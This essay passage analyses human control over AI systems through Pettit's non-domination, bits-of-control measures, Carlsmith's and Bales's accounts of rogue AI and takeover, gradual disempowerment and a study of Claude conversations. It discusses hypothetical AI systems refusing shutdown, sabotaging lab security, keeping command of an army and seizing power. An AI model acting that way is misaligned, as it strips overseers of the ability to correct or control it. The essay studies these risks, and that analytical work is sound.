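Even an AI that follows all four goals might do so only because it chooses to. Pettit compares this to living under a kindly master. The master lets his subject do as she likes, so for now she can act on her preferences, whatever they are. That would end if he changed his mind or she lost his favour. Pettit argues that this is too fragile to count as freedom. If it did count, a subject with a hostile master could make herself free by learning to flatter him.

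*The instability of freedom as noninterference* (2011), a later paper by Pettit, explains the point using doors. For Hobbes, a person is free if the door she wants to go through is open. Isaiah Berlin requires every door to be open, including those she doesn't want to use. Pettit also requires that there be no powerful doorkeeper who could close one. An AI that always pursues A meets Hobbes's condition as long as she wants A. An AI that follows any of the four goals meets Berlin's condition, but it meets Pettit's only if it couldn't successfully refuse.

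The goal-swap test misses this last condition, because a system that could refuse but never does still carries 2 bits. Detecting the condition requires varying the system's preferences as well, as Dowding's definition does.

Some AI systems obey a person except when they disagree with her. Suppose she is equally likely to want A, B, C or D, and the system does what she wants except that it does A when she wants D. The outcome is A half the time and B or C a quarter of the time each, so she has 1.5 bits of control instead of 2. If she never wants D, she will never find out that the system would refuse it. How much the missing half bit matters depends on what D is. If D is forging someone's signature, the refusal protects somebody else, and most people would want it. If D is switching the system off, she may be unable to recover the other 1.5 bits when she needs to.

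Everyone depends on other people's goodwill. A surgeon could kill the patient on the table, and a general's troops could mutiny. Pettit's standard allows for this, because he accepts that independence comes in degrees, according to how hard it is for others to impose their will. Surgeons face courts and professional bodies, and a patient can usually find another surgeon. So it seems better to say that an AI system's ability to refuse makes a person's control less secure than to say that it leaves her with none. Her control is only slightly less secure if she could replace the AI next week, but if nobody could stop it, her control is about as secure as the subject's freedom under the kindly master.

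A person can have control over an AI system without giving it orders all the time. Pettit calls control virtual when a person leaves an arrangement alone because it gives her what she wants, but would revise it if it stopped doing so. Most people who delegate to AI systems would probably say they have this kind of control. It requires that they would notice when the results went wrong and could still do something about it, and operators who are out of practice may be unable to do either.

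### When the AI system knows better

An AI system may understand a person's interests better than she does. Suppose a patient has one of four aims, such as living as long as possible or avoiding pain, and a different treatment best serves each aim. She asks for the right treatment only half the time, and otherwise asks for one of the other three at random. Whether the system gives her control depends on whether we judge control by her aim or by her request.

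| What the AI system does | Bits from her aim to the treatment | Bits from her first request to the treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Gives her the treatment she asks for | 0.21 | 2 |
| Overrides her and gives the treatment that serves her aim | 2 | 0.21 |
| Explains the treatments, and she changes her request to fit her aim | 2 | 0.21 |

If the system does as she asks, she has full control over the treatment but little over the result she wanted from it. If it overrides her, her aim fully determines what happens and her request hardly matters. The explaining system scores the same as the overriding one, but with the explaining system she makes the final choice herself and can see why.

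The explaining system and the AI that changes her goal to suit its plan both change her mind, but what she wants after the explanation depends on what she cared about to begin with. If she had cared most about avoiding pain, the same explanation would have led her to another treatment, whereas a manipulative system would have led her to the same treatment whatever her aim was. This gives a way to tell advice from manipulation when her aim is stable, but it doesn't help when a persuasive system changes the aim too.

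Lukes and Haglund's example of shaped preferences shows how hard such cases are to judge. They argue that powerful actors can lead people to hold beliefs that work against their own interests, and cite a writer's account of working-class voters in Kansas who supported policies that would harm them. Readers will find the example convincing only if they think the writer understood the voters' interests better than the voters did. Similarly, anyone who trusts an AI system's account of what a person "really" wants assumes that the system understands the person's interests better than the person does.

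A person may be unable to tell whether an AI has worked out her true aim or credits everybody with the same aim, since either AI can tell her that she would thank it if she understood. This is a good reason for an AI to explain rather than override, even where both would lead to the same treatment. But an explanation gives her control only if she can follow it, and she may not be able to if the system knows far more than she does. The doctors in Sen's example also thought they knew better, and they still followed the unconscious patient's preference.

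### Disempowerment and loss of control

*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes three things people might mean when they say AI could disempower humans. Domination is illegitimate power over someone. Incapacitation is the loss of the capacity to build a good life, for example because people can no longer get food and shelter or form social connections. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the shape of civilisation.

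Bales rejects the simplest argument that humans must lose power if AI systems gain it, because instrumental convergence is about power to do things, not power over others. A researcher who cures cancer becomes richer and more able to act, and so do the patients, whereas domination always has a victim. The argument therefore needs a further premise, such as that AI systems will use up resources people need, or will seek power over people to use their labour or stop them from interfering. Bales thinks AI systems may seek power over people only within a certain range of abilities, since a weak system couldn't overpower humans and a very strong one might have nothing to gain or fear from them.

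He deliberately avoids calling power zero-sum. That claim would require showing that one party gains the same thing the other loses, and that both can be measured on one scale. This caution fairly applies to any attempt to add up human and AI control. Bits provide a common scale, but a bit of control over one's own medical treatment is hardly the same thing as a bit of control over the future of civilisation.

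Bales assumes that AI systems don't care about human flourishing, but his categories also apply to intent-aligned systems. Incapacitation looks unlikely, since such a system would be trying to give people what they want. Disenfranchisement is easier to imagine. In one of Bales's scenarios, humans keep Earth and live well there while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. If those systems followed human wishes and changed course when the wishes changed, humans would still influence that civilisation. But if they were carrying out wishes that humans had expressed centuries earlier, living humans would have no say in it.

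In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses "loss of control" more narrowly. He says an AI has gone rogue if it seeks power in problematic ways, such as resisting shutdown or manipulating its users, and neither its user nor its designer intended this. Humans lose control when rogue AIs become the dominant actors on the planet. If people voluntarily hand over their companies, courts and armies to AIs, they have not lost control by this definition, although they would decide much less afterwards.

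He treats access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, such as cures for diseases, as a separate goal. People can avoid losing control without getting the benefits, an outcome he calls "costly non-failure". Access requires only that some humans could use AI in these ways if they chose to, so they would have it even if they never used AI to cure cancer. People could also receive cures from a system they had no way of directing.

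| Situation | Rogue AI in charge | People receive the benefits | People decide what happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent AI | No | Mostly not | Yes |
| People use AI systems and keep the last word | No | Yes | Yes |
| People hand over every decision for good, and the systems serve them well | No | Yes | No |
| AI systems seize power and treat people well | Yes | Yes | No |

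The last two situations differ in how the AI systems got their power, but people decide equally little once the systems have it. Consent makes the handover more legitimate, but it doesn't make the systems' later decisions human ones unless people can reverse them or the systems continue to follow what people want. Handing over power also makes it easier for systems to go rogue later. Carlsmith notes, for example, that an AI that does most of a laboratory's security work can sabotage that security more easily.

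Carlsmith expects the pressure to hand over control to AI systems to increase. These systems might make choices that people can hardly understand and have better models of "what we would really want" than people themselves. He thinks people should perhaps hand over everything eventually, but he would rather aim first for a world where they still try to understand and shape their situation, with AI systems as honest and helpful assistants.

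### Whose intent

Christiano defines intent alignment as a relation between an AI and one operator, H. So even when the commander's argument succeeds, it shows only that the AI's power belongs to H, not to humans in general.

Carlsmith gives the example of a dictator who puts an AI general in charge of his army. The general invades another country and seizes its territory. If the dictator intended this, the general has not gone rogue. It would go rogue if it ignored his instructions or refused to give the army back. Suppose the general would have invaded whichever of four countries the dictator picked. He then has 2 bits of control over which country is invaded, and the people who live there have none. His power over them is also domination in Bales's sense, so he gains power at their expense.

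A human army gives a dictator less power than a perfectly aligned AI army would. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, so he needs the cooperation of many other people to stay in power. A perfectly aligned AI army removes that check. The better it passes the goal-swap test for him, the more of its power is his and the less anyone else can do to restrain him.

The problem also arises between people who wish each other well. Suppose two flatmates share a heating system with four settings, and each is equally likely to prefer any of them, whatever the other prefers. If an AI always follows one flatmate, she has 2 bits of control and the other has none. If it tosses a coin each day to decide whom to follow, and neither knows the result in advance, each has about 0.45 bits. If one chooses either the warm pair of settings or the cool pair, and the other chooses within that pair, each has 1 bit.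 The AI can be entirely faithful in all three arrangements, but none of them gives both flatmates 2 bits. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (2025) argues that an objective that seems aligned when there is one person can become misaligned when there are several.

Developers and users can also want different things from the same system. Carlsmith counts an AI as rogue only if neither of them intended what it did, so a system that follows its developer against its user isn't rogue. If the developer decided that the system should refuse goal D, the half bit that the user loses goes to the developer, not the AI. Sometimes nobody intended the result. Carlsmith imagines a written specification whose wording implies that the AI should lie about itself in a situation the writers never considered, such as questioning by a terrorist. Where the intention is unclear, he suggests asking whether the writers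 would have strongly rejected the behaviour after a little reflection. That test would settle the case of an AI that plans to kill everyone, but not a dispute between a developer and its users about what the system should refuse.

The AI systems may also have their own interests. Carlsmith fears that his work could help people control beings who can be wronged, and he compares them to workers without pay or rights. If he is right to worry, commanding an army of perfectly obedient AI systems could be domination even if the commander uses it only for good.

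## How individual gains can add up to a collective loss

Even if every AI system faithfully follows the person who directs it, people can collectively lose control that none of them meant to give up. A company that hands its purchasing to an AI agent weighs its own gains and losses but has little reason to count the small harms to everyone else. If enough companies delegate, those harms can add up to more than the companies' combined gains.

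### A game of ten firms

Suppose ten firms each decide whether to delegate their management to AI systems. Delegating earns a firm 3 but costs every firm, itself included, 1. The cost might arise because each firm's staff are the other firms' customers, and they spend less once they lose their jobs. A firm that delegates gains 3 − 1 = 2 whatever the others do, so all ten delegate. Each then has the 3 it earned, minus 1 for each of the ten decisions to delegate:

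3 − 10 = −7

If no firm had delegated, each would have 0. The firms face the same incentives as the players in Salib and Goldstein's prisoner's dilemma, but here nobody attacks anyone, and every AI system may do exactly what its firm wants.

This result depends on most of the cost of delegating falling on other firms. One firm's decision costs the ten firms 10 in total, but that firm bears only 1. In general, if delegating earns a firm b and costs each of n firms c, firms delegate when b is greater than c, and they all end up worse off when b is less than nc. With b at 3 and ten firms, delegation leads to a collective loss only if c is between 0.3 and 3. At a cost of 0.2, all ten would delegate and each would come out ahead by 1. At a cost of 4, no firm would delegate. The game shows that a collective loss is possible, but finding out whether real delegation has a cost in that range takes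 evidence from outside the game.

The gain and the loss also have to be measured on the same scale. If the 3 is profit and the 1 is influence over how society develops, a firm will see the gain in its accounts and may never notice the loss.

An agreement not to delegate can help even if only some firms join. If four firms abstain, each gives up 3 and avoids a cost of 4, so each is 1 better off than if all ten had delegated. But the six firms outside the agreement give up nothing and gain 4 each, and any member could gain 2 by leaving. A firm that abstains is always 3 behind those that delegate, so competition may eliminate it even if its managers understand the game. A tax of more than 2 on delegating would remove the incentive to delegate, if a government could impose it on all ten firms.

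### Why societies have served their members

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that something similar could happen to whole societies without any AI system seeking power. According to the paper, economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present for two reasons. The first is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The second is that these systems need people to function. A government that depends on taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content. Even a dictator needs people to staff his police, and they can refuse orders. The second reason is easy to overlook because every known society has depended on its people.

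AI could remove a government's need for its citizens. If AI systems do most of the work, generate most of the tax revenue and police the streets, a government loses much less by ignoring its citizens. Elections might continue, but citizens would have little to withhold if politicians disregarded the result. Culture could also come to depend less on people. A destructive ideology has so far needed living followers to spread it, which limited how much it could harm them. AI systems could keep spreading it whatever happened to the followers.

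Rentier states, which live off income such as oil revenue, are the nearest thing to a test. Kulveit and colleagues point out that these states depend less on their citizens and can use their wealth to keep elites and the army loyal. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions can outlast some of the dependence that helped to create them. Norway still needs its people's work, though, so we can't infer from it what would happen if a state needed neither their taxes nor their labour.

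### How it would work in the economy

Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US output, and Kulveit and colleagues say labour's share of output has been around 60 per cent for more than a century. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work for wages, and she pays for it with her own wages. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people get their money by working.

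Companies face several pressures to replace workers with AI. A company can copy an AI system for the cost of computing power and run it all day, whereas a person takes years to train. Employers also have to pay social security contributions and meet safety standards for human workers, but few such requirements apply to AI systems. A company that insists on close human oversight will fall behind one that doesn't. Human skills may start to decline before AI replaces workers, because people are less willing to train for jobs they expect AI to take, and companies are less willing to train them. The resulting shortage of skilled people then increases the need for AI.

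Wages may rise before they fall, so a long period of rising pay would not refute the argument. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues base on earlier simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages grow while AI automates some tasks, then collapse before AI has automated all of them.

The argument covers two outcomes, and people become poorer in only one of them. Suppose workers earn 60 of the 100 an economy produces, and AI then quadruples output.

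| | Total output | Workers' share | Workers' income | Other income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 60% | 60 | 40 |
| Relative disempowerment | 400 | 20% | 80 | 320 |
| Absolute disempowerment | 400 | 10% | 40 | 360 |

In the middle row, workers are a third richer, but their spending guides only a fifth of the economy instead of three fifths. That might be enough for someone who only wants to live well. But a smaller share hurts workers when people compete for things in fixed supply. If AI companies bid up land and energy until everything workers buy costs twice as much, their 80 will buy only what 40 used to. The same danger can arise in Mohseni's bargaining model.

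People also become less able to deliberately steer employers and industries. A strike costs an employer little if AI systems can do the work, and an industry that people refuse to work for on moral grounds can use AI systems instead.

### How one system's trouble spreads to the others

The state might protect people from such an economy, and public opinion might protect them from such a state, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between these systems can also work against people. For decades, the tobacco industry used its money to sway government policy and public attitudes. In the game of ten firms, a tax would solve the problem, but the firms can lobby the government that would impose it, and the more they earn by delegating, the more they can spend on lobbying.

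Even a remedy that works may leave people dependent on something else.

| Problem | Remedy | New dependence |
|---|---|---|
| People lose their wages | The state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income | People need the state for their income, while the state no longer needs their taxes |
| AI-made content manipulates people | The state regulates what AI systems may publish | The state gains power over how citizens see the world |
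| The state stops listening | Citizens vote directly on more questions | Policy depends more on opinions that AI systems may have shaped |

The top row is the most troubling. When someone loses her wages and lives on government payments instead, she loses the leverage she had as a taxpayer, and the government gains leverage over her. Even if the payments are generous and she is comfortable, she has less control than before. That doesn't make the payments a mistake, because losing her wages without them would be worse.

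### What the figures on US incomes can tell

American workers' share of output fell to 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since Bureau of Labor Statistics records began in 1947, according to Crosby (2026) in *A new low for American workers*. It had been 53.7 per cent a quarter earlier and 63.9 per cent in early 2000. This measure covers only the business sector and counts part of what the self-employed earn as wages. A broader measure, labour's share of gross domestic income, was 51 per cent in the first quarter, according to the socialist news site WSWS (2026). By December, Common Dreams was reporting in the headline of *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) that workers' income had dropped below half of GDP for the first time since 1929.

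The figures move in the direction that the argument predicts, but AI is only one possible cause. Sunil (2026), in *US workers’ share of GDP falls to record low*, names automation, globalisation and weaker unions as causes. Large falls in the 2000s came long before today's AI systems. *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), by economists at the New York Fed, compares those falls with the latest one. S&P Global (2026) reports that the economists found similar forces at work within industries, and one of them added that the share seems to be falling in all industries. If AI were the main cause, the fall would probably be concentrated in the industries that use it most.

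Workers' pay has also risen in absolute terms. In *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, econjared quotes figures showing that hourly wages bought 3 per cent more than at the end of 2019, while profits had grown by 50 per cent. At most, these figures suggest relative disempowerment, and only for workers. Profits go to shareholders, who are also people, so the change so far is mainly a shift of income from some humans to others.

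Kulveit and colleagues propose measures that would test their argument more directly, such as AI's share of output, counted separately from labour and capital, and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. Labour's share of income doesn't measure who makes decisions, since a company could double its profits with humans making every decision, or keep them flat while AI systems made nearly all of them.

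### What people hand over in conversation

Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, also worked with researchers at Anthropic on *Who's in Charge?*, a study of 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. *Who's in Charge?* counts a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. For example, someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest might believe an AI system that wrongly calls the forest scrubland. She might instead adopt the system's view of how much forests matter, or let it write a public comment that misstates her position.

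A conversation rarely reveals a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for such distortion. They had Claude models rate the conversations, and no human read them.

| What the conversation could distort | A severe case | Severe potential | Signs that distortion occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to Claude | 0.01% to 0.08% | None found |
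| Actions | The user leaves many decisions to Claude, in several areas of life | 0.01% to 0.08% | 0.018% |

The last column includes conversations where the potential was only moderate. In some of them, users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

The rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and under 1 per cent of those about software. Software conversations made up roughly 40 per cent of the total.

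These numbers are rough. Over 95 per cent of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, a loose standard on a scale with only four levels. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for most of the 0.076 per cent. On the other hand, the researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so they missed anyone who later regretted Claude's advice and never returned to say so. The study also covers only Claude.

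In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't tell whether Claude changed, its users changed, or different people began leaving ratings. Users gave above-average ratings to conversations with this potential. They also rated conversations above average when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but not when they had acted against their values. Because of these ratings, the study warns about optimising AI systems for short-term satisfaction.

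The study provides less evidence about collective loss than its subject might suggest, because the researchers looked for individuals whom a conversation had left worse off. In the game, every firm gains from its own decision and understands it perfectly well, so society could lose control even if the rates in the table were zero. The researchers do suggest one connection, which is that people working with AI will probably compete with unaided people before AI systems compete on their own. If the assisted people win because they are faster, even though their work reflects their values poorly, the work that shapes society will gradually reflect human values less.

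### Whether institutions slow the process enough

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but at a pace set more by how quickly people and organisations change than by what AI systems can do. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years. They see institutions as an important source of stability that also needs serious reform. Two of them had earlier compared AI to electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*.

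They also see AI systems doing increasingly better on tasks with a clear test of success than on open-ended ones. In their first trials, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. Running a company or a ministry is largely open-ended work, so if the gap lasts, people may be needed there for longer than AI progress in mathematics or programming suggests.

A slower pace gives people more time but doesn't by itself change where the incentives lead. If one more of the ten firms delegated each year, all ten would still be at −7 after ten years. The outcome depends on whether anyone uses the time to change the payoffs, and on whether the obstacles survive competition. Clinical trials survive because the law requires them of every drug company. A company's own custom of having a manager approve each contract may disappear once a rival does without it. Kapoor and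 colleagues seem right about obstacles that the law imposes on every company, and Kulveit and colleagues about those that a company can drop on its own.

Kapoor and colleagues also warn against treating every obstacle as worth keeping. They cite resistance to self-driving cars, which are safer than human drivers. If the loss from delegation in the game is 0.2 and not 1, a ban would deprive every firm of a gain.

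### Whether law and ownership could replace labour

Many people already have income and rights that don't depend on their work. Pensioners vote, and courts enforce a landlord's claim to rent whether or not anyone needs his labour. Perhaps humans could stop working and keep their rights as owners and citizens. In the economy that grew from 100 to 400, a public fund that received 15 per cent of output could pay people the 60 they used to earn, even if wages fell to zero.

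However, owners can lose wealth and power relative to others while keeping everything they own. Kulveit and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite its strong initial position. If an estate grows by 2 per cent a year in an economy that grows by 10 per cent, its share halves in about nine years. A fund that owned part of every company, including new ones, would avoid this problem, so the example is a better argument against relying on existing private wealth than against public ownership.

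People can receive income from a fund without controlling what it owns. If a company's AI systems act too fast for its shareholders to follow, the shareholders may still get dividends but have almost no say in what the company does.

Property and pensions also depend on courts and police to enforce them. States have seized property and revoked rights even when they needed people's labour. Humans without economic leverage would have to rely on whoever commands the enforcers. If AI police obeyed only the head of government, everyone else's claims would be less secure than they are with human police. Those claims might be more secure if AI police followed the law even against the head of government, but someone would have to build them that way and prevent anyone from changing them. Citizens have the most leverage to demand this while the state still needs them.

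Kulveit and colleagues suggest that governments restrict AI systems' ownership of assets, tax AI revenues and require human oversight of critical decisions. They expect such rules to be mostly stopgaps, because the more profit a rule prevents, the stronger the incentive to evade it, and countries that refuse to adopt it may become the most powerful. Restricting ownership also conflicts with Salib and Goldstein's plan to let AI systems own property so that they have a reason to keep the peace. If AI systems reliably do what people intend, they don't need that reason, and restricting ownership helps keep wealth in human hands. But if they have goals of their own, the restriction may remove one of their few reasons to cooperate.
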